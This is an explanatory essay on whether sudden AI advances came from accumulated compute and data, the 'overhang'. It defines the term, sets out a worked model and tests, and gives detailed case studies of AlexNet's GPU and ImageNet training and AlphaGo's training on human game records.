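# Accumulated compute and data behind sudden advances in AI history

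## What an overhang is and how to recognise one in the historical record

Several of the best-known advances in artificial intelligence (AI) came when researchers applied a new method to hardware or data that already existed. AlexNet, which in 2012 beat rival programs at naming the objects in photographs, ran on chips designed for video games. AlphaGo, which in 2016 defeated one of the world's best players of the board game Go, learned partly from records of human games. The translation systems introduced around the same time learned from documents that human translators had produced over decades, and later language models learned from text already on the web.

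One explanation for sudden advances in AI is that compute and data had accumulated before anyone knew how to use them, so the first workable method produced years' worth of gains at once. Writers on AI call this accumulation an *overhang*. A rival explanation is that research groups began to spend far more than before and got better results for it. The difference matters because growing budgets give some warning of an advance, while an overhang can lead to a sudden one after a quiet decade. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what goes into training a neural network and a more precise definition of "overhang" than is usually given.

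### What goes into training a neural network

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result. How strongly one unit affects another depends on an adjustable number called a *parameter*, which is set through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as a process in which an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the strength of its connections when the network makes mistakes. In a network for images, the first layers might learn to respond to edges and basic shapes, and the deeper layers to combinations of these, such as faces. Researchers call the trained network a model.

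*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a network, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) sets out a widely used approximation in which training compute is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples processed. A network with twice the parameters, trained on twice the examples, therefore needs about four times the compute. For language models the unit of data is the *token*, a word or a piece of a word. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a *graphics processing unit* (GPU), a chip built to draw images, is also fast at this.

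More data usually helps because a pattern that recurs across a million examples is less likely to be an accident than one that recurs across a hundred. More parameters let a model make finer distinctions, and using more of either takes more compute. The improvement is surprisingly regular. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute. This means every tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.05, for instance, three tenfold increases take the loss from 1 to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71. Each drop is smaller than the last, but over a few tenfold increases the drops are roughly equal.

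Even large increases in compute and data improve a language model only modestly. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) reports that, for one kind of language model, using a hundred times more compute to train a network ten times larger on a dataset ten times larger lowered the loss by only about 0.5 nats. (A nat is a unit of information. A fall of 0.5 means that the network gives the word that actually comes next about 1.65 times as much probability as before, on a geometric average.) A tenfold increase in compute therefore lowered the loss by roughly a quarter of a nat, so an accumulation of hardware and data has to be enormous to explain a sudden advance.

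*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that the scaling law for any one resource holds only while the other two are not in short supply. A large collection of text does little for a network too small to absorb it, or for a laboratory without the chips to process it. Data may therefore seem to have gone unused for lack of a new method when the actual shortage was hardware. The same work warns that the exact formula may be an artifact of how researchers fit their curves, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a scaling law can summarise behaviour without fully explaining its cause.

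### Competing definitions

Early writers on overhangs were concerned with running AI systems, not training them. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, reporting on a talk with Carl Shulman, asked what would happen if nobody could work out the software for human-level AI until long after the hardware was good enough, and hardware kept improving in the meantime. Once the software arrived, its owners could immediately run many copies of it, or very fast ones. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the same situation a "computing overhang" and thought it could let AIs quickly outnumber people. AI Impacts, a research group that works on AI forecasting, similarly defined an overhang in *Hardware overhang* (2018) as a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time somebody develops the software.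 It also described the opposite case, in which the software arrives while suitable hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful systems are expensive and therefore rare.

In a more recent variant, an overhang can form without a long wait for software. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025), a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that if building an AI strains the supply of computing power, the end of training frees a large amount of hardware to run copies of it.

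*Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) shifted the emphasis from hardware to recognition. It describes an overhang as a state in which people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but have not done so "because no-one's realised it's possible". Jones was writing about the language model GPT-3 and what large companies could afford to spend on bigger versions of it, so the unused resource was largely money.

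By 2023 the term had gained more meanings. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, reported no consensus among researchers and got different answers from friends. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this concept useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim that hardware is sufficient is meaningless unless it specifies the methods. The best candidate for a standard definition was that an overhang exists "to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up", but Stein-Perlman advised avoiding the term or defining it at every use. The replies gave this advice some support, since one reader listed seven different things for which they used the term.

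Nobody has settled the word's meaning since. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* (2025) applied it to programmers who had not yet learned to exploit the AI tools on their machines. A month later OpenAI, in *AI for self empowerment* (2026), defined a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. In both uses, the idle resource is a finished AI system, and the shortage is in its users' skills or habits.

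In the policy debate, an overhang is something a ban might create. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, imagines a law that stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips keep improving. When the law lapses, developers can immediately train much larger systems than before. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) argues that people who raise this worry are often unclear about whether they think a pause would do net harm or would merely help less than its supporters hope.

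An imposed pause and a missing method both leave resources idle, but in a pause developers know what they would do and are legally barred from doing it, whereas before AlexNet or AlphaGo researchers lacked a method that worked. Heninger, who looked for precedents in other technologies, also distinguishes an overhang due to policy from a stall for technical reasons followed by rapid growth under a new paradigm. A ban on AI progress would probably slow chip progress too, because AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, whereas hardware built for video games improves whether or not AI researchers have a use for it. Cases of missing methods therefore provide rather little evidence about what would follow a pause.

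From here on, *overhang* means a gap between what existing resources would allow and what current methods get out of them. Stein-Perlman's objection also applies to this definition, because what resources would allow depends on the method used. That is a serious difficulty for claims about the future, but for past cases we can specify the method that actually arrived. For example, we can ask how well AlexNet's design would have done on the chips and photographs of 2008, and that question is definite, though hard to answer.

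A *resource stock* is hardware or data that existed before a breakthrough and could have been used for it. The *overhang model* is the claim that a sudden advance happened because a new method made use of a resource stock that had been largely idle. An overhang can exist without causing an advance, so showing that the model is right takes more than finding an overhang.

### A worked example

Suppose that a resource stock grows tenfold every five years. It could be the amount of computing that a fixed budget buys. Suppose also that the method in use cannot exploit the growth, that a better method could, and that for the better method each tenfold increase is worth *k* points on some test. The two methods score the same, 50 points, on the stock of year 0. After *t* years the stock has grown by a factor of 10^(*t*/5), so the better method would score

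50 + *k* × *t*/5

while the old one still scores 50. If the new method arrives after *T* idle years, the score jumps by *kT*/5. Ten idle years give 2*k* at once. After that the surplus is gone, and the score can rise only as fast as the stock grows, by *k* points every five years. With *k* set at 10, the figures are these:

| Year | Stock (year 0 = 1) | Old method | New method, if it arrives in year 5 | New method, if it arrives in year 10 |
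| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | – | – |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 60 | – |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 80 |

A method that arrives later produces a larger jump, but the score in year 15 is the same.

Real methods usually make more use of the growing stock than the old method in the table does. If the old method captures a share *u* of the benefit that the new method would get from the stock, the jump shrinks to (1 − *u*) × *kT*/5. Progress at the old rate would have taken (1 − *u*)*T*/*u* years to get as far, and a jump measured in these years is called a *discontinuity*. After ten years, the discontinuity would be 40 years if the old method captured a fifth of the benefit, ten years if it captured half, and little more than a year if it captured nine tenths, which nobody would notice in noisy data. A large stock is therefore not evidence of a large overhang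 if people were already making decent use of it.

The example also assumes that the new method can use the whole surplus on the day it arrives, which is doubtful. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), which is about pauses, describes two extremes. Developers either catch up with where they would have been or merely resume progress at the old rate. The table follows the first. Under the second, a method that arrived in year 10 would start from 50 and climb two points a year, with no jump. Stein-Perlman expects something in between, partly because developers learn from practice and a very large training run goes better after a somewhat smaller one. If researchers could use ten times as much of the stock each year as the year before, the score would climb ten points a year and meet the line in the table after two and a half years. This would still look like a jump on a chart covering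 decades, but a year-by-year chart would show a steep but gradual rise.

### Five tests

Higher spending can produce the same sudden gain. Suppose instead that existing methods can use more computing, but nobody has paid for it. A group that raises its spending a hundredfold then gains 2*k* points, exactly as much as ten idle years would give. Under this *budget explanation*, the advance came from spending much more and required no cheap or idle resource. The size of the gain cannot distinguish the two explanations, so the evidence has to come from the circumstances of the advance.

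An overhang first requires an *idle stock* of hardware or data. It must have existed before the breakthrough, in sufficient quantity and at a price researchers could pay, while the methods of the day got little from it. "Idle" means unused for the purpose in question, so a chip that runs video games all day can still count. Under the budget explanation, we would expect the group to have bought or built most of what it used. Many projects do some of both, so the difference is often one of proportion. Suppose a project uses a thousand times more computing than its predecessors, with a factor of ten coming from cheaper chips and a factor of a hundred from higher spending. If each tenfold increase counts equally, spending accounts for two thirds of the gain.

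Whether the new method *depends* on the larger stock is a separate question, because a method can be better even without one. If the new method had scored 65 on the stock of year 0, where the old method scored 50, the idea alone would account for 15 points of any later jump. The overhang model requires a *compute-dependent advance*, an improvement whose benefit is small at low training compute and grows with scale (or the equivalent for data). The clean way to test for one is to run both methods on both amounts. In the worked example, the old method scores 50 on either stock, while the new method scores 50 on the small stock and 70 on the large one. Under the budget explanation, the old method would also have gained from the large stock, and only the cost kept anyone from trying.

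A *jump above trend* is what most people mean by a sudden advance, but on its own it is the weakest evidence of an overhang, because a leap in spending also produces one. The following years are more informative. If an overhang caused the jump, then once the surplus is gone, progress should slow to the pace set by growth in the stock, which is two points a year in the example. If the cause is spending that grows tenfold every year, the score rises by ten points a year on top of those two until spending stops growing. However, Stein-Perlman lists a feedback loop in AI progress in which advances bring revenue and investment, which pay for more advances. An overhang can therefore set off a spending boom that hides the slowdown, so a record of scores is of limited use without a record of costs.

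*Quick repetition by others* should follow if the stock was cheap and open to all, because the method was the only scarce ingredient and publication reveals it. The *replication lag* is the time between a breakthrough's publication and the first independent system that matches it. If money was the scarce ingredient, only rich groups can repeat the result at first. In the example, a laboratory with a hundredth of the necessary budget has to wait ten years for prices to fall far enough. Who repeated the result therefore matters as well as how soon. A long lag does not refute the overhang model, though, because a company may own the stock, such as records of its users' behaviour, or outsiders may lack know-how that the publication left out.

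The last test is timing. If an overhang explains the gain, *its size should depend on when the method arrives*. In the example, a method gains 10 points if it arrives after five idle years, 20 after ten and 30 after fifteen. Sandberg's argument about human-level AI uses the same reasoning. If software is the hard part, it will arrive late and its effects will be sharp, and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth. If a larger budget explains the gain, its size depends on the amount spent, and a hundredfold increase in spending adds the same 20 points in year 3 as in year 10.

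This test calls for *counterfactual dating*, which means estimating the earliest date at which a breakthrough could have happened with the resources then available. Researchers can't rerun history with AlexNet in 2005, but they can, for example, limit a new method to the data and computing power of an earlier year and see what it achieves. In the worked example, the new method could have been invented in year 0, but anyone who tried it then would have found it no better than the old one and might reasonably have dropped it.

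## Image recognition in 2012: graphics processors and the ImageNet dataset

In autumn 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest in which programs name the objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network, later called AlexNet after its main programmer, Alex Krizhevsky, learned from more than a million labelled photographs using two graphics cards built for video games. The cards and the photographs both existed before AlexNet but had very different origins.

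### Gaming chips as research hardware

An ordinary processor (CPU) does its calculations largely one after another. A graphics processor (GPU) has many small units that calculate at the same time, because video games have to draw many parts of the screen at once. Training a neural network can be split up in much the same way, since each layer repeats the same calculation on different numbers.

*Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2006) pointed out that every PC had a GPU by the mid-2000s, and reported that a small two-layer network ran more than three times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) reported that a GPU made convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to, 3.1 to 4.1 times faster. The GPU itself contributed little to this speedup, because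 rearranging the calculation and using a standard matrix library had already made the CPU 2.4 to 3.0 times faster.

These chips were also awkward to use. Until 2007, the only way to program a GPU was to translate the problem into a set of graphical operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). Dan Cireşan, who later built some of the best early GPU networks, considered doing this in 2006 for a line-detection program but decided it would take too long, he recalled in NVIDIA's *CUDA Spotlight*.

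NVIDIA, which made these GPUs, removed the obstacle with CUDA, a system for writing general-purpose GPU programs in a version of the C language. NVIDIA announced CUDA in 2006, and the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) dates its release to 2007. Few people wanted it at first. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, and that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had scientific uses such as weather simulation in mind, not neural networks.

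A few researchers quickly began using graphics processors to train neural networks. Cireşan had been running experiments on 20 computers and still had to keep his networks small. His doctoral adviser bought a GTX 280 card the week it was released in 2008, and Cireşan spent much of that summer writing CUDA code. In Toronto, Krizhevsky (2009), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, described a student project that ran convolutions, which took up 90% of training time, over a hundred times faster than a CPU. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, cut the training time of a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. The comparable networks they found in the literature had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional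 Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, trained a large convolutional network on one example in 34 milliseconds, compared with 3.75 seconds on a CPU. They planned to move on to several GPUs and high-resolution photographs, much as AlexNet's designers later did.

*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) described a program that others later called DanNet. Users could freely change the number, size and connections of its layers, whereas programmers had hard-coded earlier GPU versions of convolutional networks to suit the chips. One pass through the training images took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU.

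| Work | Speedup on a GPU | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steinkraus and colleagues | over 3 | a 3 GHz Pentium 4 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues | 3.1 to 4.1 | conventional CPU code |
| Krizhevsky | 125 to 150, convolution only | a Core 2 Duo |
| Raina and colleagues | up to about 70 | both cores of a CPU, with optimised code |
| Scherer and Behnke | 95 to 115 | a single CPU thread |
| Cireşan and colleagues | 10 to 60 | a compiler-optimised CPU version |

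The speedups are not strictly comparable. Scherer and Behnke's baseline used only one thread of a processor that could run several, which exaggerates the GPU's advantage, while Raina and colleagues used the faster of two optimised matrix libraries for theirs. But the difference between the programs of 2006 and those written in CUDA is too large for the choice of baseline to explain. Newer chips account for part of that difference. Cireşan and colleagues made their program two to three times faster just by replacing a GTX 285 with a GTX 480, the next generation of card.

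DanNet also won four contests in a row, according to *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution* (2021) by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the Swiss group in which Cireşan worked. The contests were on Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs that August, and biomedical images twice in 2012. DanNet's error rate in the traffic-sign contest was 0.56%. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that people got 1.19% of the same signs wrong, and that the best method without neural networks made six times as many errors as DanNet. Gaming hardware was therefore good enough for convolutional networks to win contests at least a year before AlexNet.

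### Photographs from the web, labels from paid workers

Before the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li came to Princeton in 2007, she had assembled about 9,000 images in 101 categories and noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. She now wanted a training set covering every kind of object. Existing datasets were tiny by comparison. Even in 2010, PASCAL VOC, the leading contest before ImageNet's, had 19,737 images in 20 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

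Photographs were plentiful, but nobody had reliably recorded what they showed. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, estimated that the photo-sharing site Flickr alone held more than 3 billion. Only about 10% of the images that a search engine returned for a word matched it. Another research group had already collected 80 million thumbnails through search engines without checking them, and Deng and colleagues estimated that between 10% and 25% of those matched their search words.

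The team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms together and arranges the groups from general to specific, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". Christiane Fellbaum had spent 20 years helping to build WordNet when she told Li about it in 2007, according to Princeton's engineering school. The team sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines. To get around the engines' limits on results, they added words from the more general categories ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced an average of over 10,000 candidate images per category.

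People then had to check the candidates. In a talk, Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, worked out how long this would take with 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three people looking at every image, and a speed of two images per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

The team had tried hiring undergraduates, but Amazon Mechanical Turk rescued the project. Amazon had launched this website a couple of years earlier to let people anywhere do small tasks for pay. Workers saw a set of candidate images with a definition and clicked on those that matched. Since people make mistakes, several workers had to agree on each image. The number of votes needed depended on the category, with "Burmese cat" needing more than "cat". To set the number, the team had at least ten workers vote on a sample of images from each category,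 then used their agreement to calculate how many votes would make a label trustworthy. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the images were correct.

ImageNet grew from zero images in July 2008 to 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) reports that 49,000 people in 167 countries worked on it from 2007 to 2010.

Hardly anyone noticed ImageNet at first. The 2009 conference that accepted the ImageNet paper gave it a poster session instead of a talk. Li then started the contest, with a subset of about 1,000 categories, to generate interest. According to Understanding AI, 11 teams entered in 2010, and there were fewer entries in 2011. The winners in both years used support vector machines, an established technique for drawing boundaries between categories, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result. Li later wrote that she had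 begun to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

In a 2010 talk, Fei-Fei Li reported experiments with 10,000 categories and 9 million images, half of them used for training. The simpler type of support vector machine took one CPU-year to train and a more elaborate type took six, so a single run took weeks on a cluster of computers. The accuracy was about 6.4%, which is far better than the one in 10,000 expected from guessing but of little practical use.

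### How AlexNet used the chips and the photographs

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the whole image and computes how strongly each patch matches each filter. A filter that has learned to respond to a vertical edge can therefore detect one anywhere in the image. Later layers apply their own filters to the outputs of earlier layers. Because each filter uses the same few weights at every position, convolution requires a lot of arithmetic per parameter, and a GPU can do the calculations for many positions at once.

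Yann LeCun had trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits around 1990, and Understanding AI finds few differences in architecture between those networks and AlexNet. The obvious difference was size. LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000 parameters, while *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet as having 60 million. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer. The last layer gives a probability for each of 1,000 categories.

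The Toronto team needed fast convolution code to train a network that large. Krizhevsky had been writing CUDA programs for small images since the 2009 project, and he extended them to run on several GPUs and handle large photographs.

AlexNet also used *rectified linear units*, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise, f(*x*) = max(0, *x*). Older networks passed each unit's total input through an S-shaped function such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. Where the curve is flat, changing a weight hardly changes the output, so training is slow. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with rectified linear units reached a 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

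Memory was another limit, because the network did not fit in the 3 gigabytes on a GTX 580 card. The team put half of the filters on each of two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers to save time on communication. The two-card network's error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer.

Even 1.2 million photographs were too few to train a network with 60 million parameters without *overfitting*, in which the network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. One remedy was *data augmentation*. The program cut random squares of 224 by 224 pixels from each 256 by 256 photograph and mirrored some of them, which multiplied the number of different training images by 2,048, although many were very similar. It also varied the colours slightly. The CPU prepared these variants while the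 GPUs processed the previous batch, so they added no training time. Without them, overfitting would have forced the team to use a much smaller network.

The other remedy was *dropout*. During training, the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the last three layers for each example, so that no unit could rely on particular other units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. In effect, the team used extra computing to make up for a shortage of labelled photographs, which suggests that by 2012 labels were scarcer than computing power, even with the largest labelled collection in existence.

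Training took 90 passes through the photographs and between five and six days, on a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. The speed of the cards puts a ceiling on the training compute. A GTX 580 has 512 execution units, which run at about 1.54 billion cycles per second and can do a multiplication and an addition in each cycle, so its peak is about 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second. Two cards running for five and a half days (475,000 seconds) could therefore do at most

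2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The sizes of the layers give a lower figure. Passing one image through the network takes about 0.7 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 1.4 billion operations. Working backwards through the layers to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, for a total of some 4.3 billion. For 1.2 million images and 90 passes this comes to

4.3 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

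The two figures agree if the cards ran at about 30% of their peak speed, which is plausible because chips spend much of their time moving data.

AlexNet's eleven card-days of training would have taken a single CPU nearly two years, at the sixtyfold speedup that Cireşan and colleagues measured for large networks. That is less than the six CPU-years that Li's group spent on a support vector machine, although the comparison is rough because the tasks and processors differed. But neural network training was harder to divide up. Li's group could train each category's classifier on a different machine, whereas a neural network changes its weights after every small batch of examples, and each change depends on the one before. Raina and colleagues explained that this makes the job hard to share among many computers. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large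 scale unsupervised learning*, showed that it was possible with enough machines by training a Google network with a billion connections on 16,000 CPU cores for three days. A gaming card put hundreds of processing units on one chip with shared memory, which mattered at least as much as the amount of arithmetic it could do.

### The result, and why 16.4% is also quoted

The contest scored programs by *top-5 error*, the share of test photographs for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. This is lenient, but many photographs contain more than one object. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported several versions of their system:

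| System | Top-5 error, 2012 contest |
| --- | --- |
| Runner-up, several conventional classifiers averaged | 26.2% |
| One network | 18.2% |
| One network with an extra layer, trained first on 15 million images | 16.6% |
| Five networks averaged | 16.4% |
| Seven networks averaged, two of them trained first on 15 million images | 15.3% |

The winning error rate of 15.3% came from combining seven networks. The team first trained two of them on the whole ImageNet collection of autumn 2011, which had 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then continued training them on the contest's own photographs. The 16.4% error rate came from combining five networks trained only on the contest's photographs, so it is a fairer measure of what the method could do with 1.2 million images. The estimate of 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP covers one network, so the winning entry needed well over seven times as much.

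The neural network's lead was large whichever figure is used. A single network, trained for less than a week, beat the 2012 runner-up by eight percentage points. On the 2010 contest's photographs, for which the test labels were public, a single network had an error rate of 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best previously published result.

### Schmidhuber's claim for DanNet

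Schmidhuber considers the usual account unfair. In his version, DanNet started the revolution in 2011, and AlexNet was a similar network that arrived after DanNet had won four contests. He accepts that rectified linear units and dropout helped but denies that they were necessary for winning vision contests. He argues that the only really important task at the time was to use GPUs to speed up known ways of training convolutional networks. Raschka, in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, agrees that DanNet came a year earlier and adds that even earlier GPU networks were less flexible. AlexNet's designers cited DanNet and compared their two-card arrangement to one of Cireşan's designs.

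Hsu, writing for the Computer History Museum, replies that DanNet's wins were a milestone but came on datasets much smaller and less comprehensive than ImageNet, and did not move the field of computer vision. Schmidhuber is still right that DanNet was the first deep convolutional network on GPUs to win contests. We don't know whether it would have done as well as AlexNet on ImageNet, because Cireşan's group did not enter the contest that AlexNet won. DanNet used tanh units, and if the sixfold difference in speed carried over to large photographs, one training run would have taken about a month instead of five or six days. Cireşan told NVIDIA that some of his networks trained for four weeks, so one such run was feasible. But Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining AlexNet before it beat its competitors, and at a month per run he would have had time for only about a dozen attempts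 on the same machine.

Schmidhuber's 2014 survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, supports the overhang model in one respect. It describes convolutional networks on GPUs as "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense", since the ideas were old and the new element was speed. If that is right, the advance came mostly from hardware that the games industry had paid for.

### How much was lying idle

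The GPUs clearly count as an idle stock. NVIDIA made them for games, anyone could buy them in shops, and a graduate student could train a record-breaking network on two of them. But the stock had been accumulating for only about five years, because the chips were barely usable for training neural networks before CUDA. Much of the computing power AlexNet used dated from the last two of those years, since the GTX 580 belonged to a generation that ran Cireşan's program two or three times faster than the previous one.

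The data fits this pattern less well. Flickr's users and other people had put billions of photographs online for their own reasons, and WordNet came from two decades of work on language. But Li's group made the labels between 2008 and 2011 specifically to improve object recognition, using research money and tens of thousands of paid workers. AlexNet learned entirely from labelled examples, so it could not have been trained on the photographs alone. ImageNet was free to the Toronto group and little used for two or three years, so in that narrower sense it was an idle stock. However, Li's group had built it before there was a method to justify the effort, so a good part of the gain from data came from a deliberate project.

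Some evidence suggests that the method depended on larger stocks of data. On a dataset of 60,000 small images, Krizhevsky's simple convolutional network of 2009 got 58% right, compared with about 65% for his best result with other methods. On a benchmark of the same size, DanNet's error rate in 2011 was 19.5%, less than a point better than the previous record of 20.4%. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the lead over the best published result was almost nine points, and on a version with about 10,000 categories and 8.9 million images it was 20 points (an error rate of 40.9% against 60.9%). The advantage therefore seems to grow with the amount of data, although the networks and tasks changed along with the datasets, so the comparison is not clean. The traffic-sign contest is also a counterexample, because DanNet beat conventional methods there by a wide margin without a dataset anywhere near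 the size of ImageNet.

The order of events does not quite fit the overhang model either, because the basic method, convolutional networks, was more than twenty years old in 2012 and predated both the hardware and the labels. The Toronto team mainly added techniques for fitting this method to GPUs and a million photographs. The overhang began only when CUDA and ImageNet became available, and AlexNet used up much of it within about three years of ImageNet's release.

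## Go in 2015 to 2017: game records, search programs and large computing clusters

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won all five of its formal games against the European Go champion, Fan Hui. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

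AlphaGo's designers could draw on almost ten years of work on search programs, large online archives of human games, and Google's computing clusters. They also rated many variants of AlphaGo with different components and amounts of hardware, so we know more about what each resource contributed than we do for AlexNet.

### Search programs on small machines

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go and 10¹²³ of chess. Chess programs look several moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had found a formula that worked well for Go.

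*Monte Carlo tree search*, which dates from 2006, judges a position by finishing the game from there many times with quick, partly random moves and counting how often each side wins. The program stores the results in a tree of possible moves and runs more of these *playouts* on moves that have done well so far. The strongest commercial programs of 2015, Crazy Stone and Zen, worked this way. Both had reached 6 dan, a strong amateur rank, on the KGS Go Server, a website where people play Go.

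According to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), most Go programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups. These programs ran on modest hardware. In the comparison with AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and Zen on eight, the best configuration each program supported.

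The main exception was MoGo, a French university program. *Parallel algorithms* (Wegner, 2008) quoted Olivier Teytaud, one of its developers, as expecting "much better results" from huge clusters. In August 2008 the Mogo Team ran it on 800 cores of the Dutch supercomputer Huygens, with a peak speed of nearly 15 teraflops (trillion operations per second). They gave the speed of Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, as 11 gigaflops, less than a thousandth of that. MoGo became the first program to beat a professional on the full board, though it received a nine-stone handicap. The poster *Supercomputer beats Go pro* lists four people working on it full time.

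Extra computing power soon brought much smaller gains. *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, 2010) reports games between two copies of MoGo, one with twice as many playouts per move as the other. On the full board, the copy with more playouts won 90.5% of games at 2,000 playouts against 1,000, but only 58.5% at 512,000 against 256,000. MoGo also failed in some positions that beginners find easy, however long it searched, especially races between two groups of stones to capture each other. In one test, where the race was already won and the right move was elsewhere, MoGo chose a good move every time with 1,000 playouts but only 58% of the time with 30,000. At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, Zen on a single four-core machine beat MoGo on twenty machines with 32 cores each.

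At least one Go team had tried a supercomputer years before AlphaGo and found that its method could not make much use of the machine.

### Records of human games

Researchers had been using game records for almost as long. *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (Stern, Herbrich and Graepel, 2006) describes a program trained on 181,000 expert games to predict a professional's next move from the pattern of stones around it. The program was right in 34% of positions. (Thore Graepel later worked on AlphaGo.) *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (Coulom, 2007) reports 34.9% accuracy after training on only 652 games. The two tests used different positions, but the earlier program used almost 300 times as much data to reach about the same accuracy, so it was not getting much from the extra games.

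Convolutional networks like AlexNet did better because a Go board is a kind of picture. By 2015 one group's network predicted expert moves with 44.4% accuracy. Another, by four people who later helped design AlphaGo, reached 55%, about as good as a 6-dan human on the same positions. Researchers had therefore already used the archives of game records, but most of the archives' value was still unused when AlphaGo's designers started.

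### How AlphaGo learned and played

AlphaGo's *policy network* assigns a probability to each legal move. The designers collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. They set aside a million positions for testing and used the rest, with every rotation and reflection, to train the 13-layer network to give a high probability to the move the human had played. Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs. The most accurate version matched the human move in 57.0% of test positions. The version used in matches was slightly less accurate (55.4%) because the designers preferred a faster network that could evaluate more positions.

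The next step was self-play, in which a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, the training program made the winners' moves more likely and the losers' less likely. Training on 10,000 batches of 128 games took a day on 50 GPUs. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

A second network, the *value network*, estimates who will win from a given position. The designers first trained it on the KGS games, but it memorised them, with an error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so 160,000 games contain only 160,000 results, however many positions they have. This archive was too small for the value network, so the designers used computing to make a better one. They had the self-play network generate over 30 million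 games and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on games the value network had seen and 0.234 on new ones. Training it took another week on 50 GPUs.

The three training runs took 1,450 GPU-days in total, compared with eleven for AlexNet. That total excludes the computation used to generate the 30 million games.

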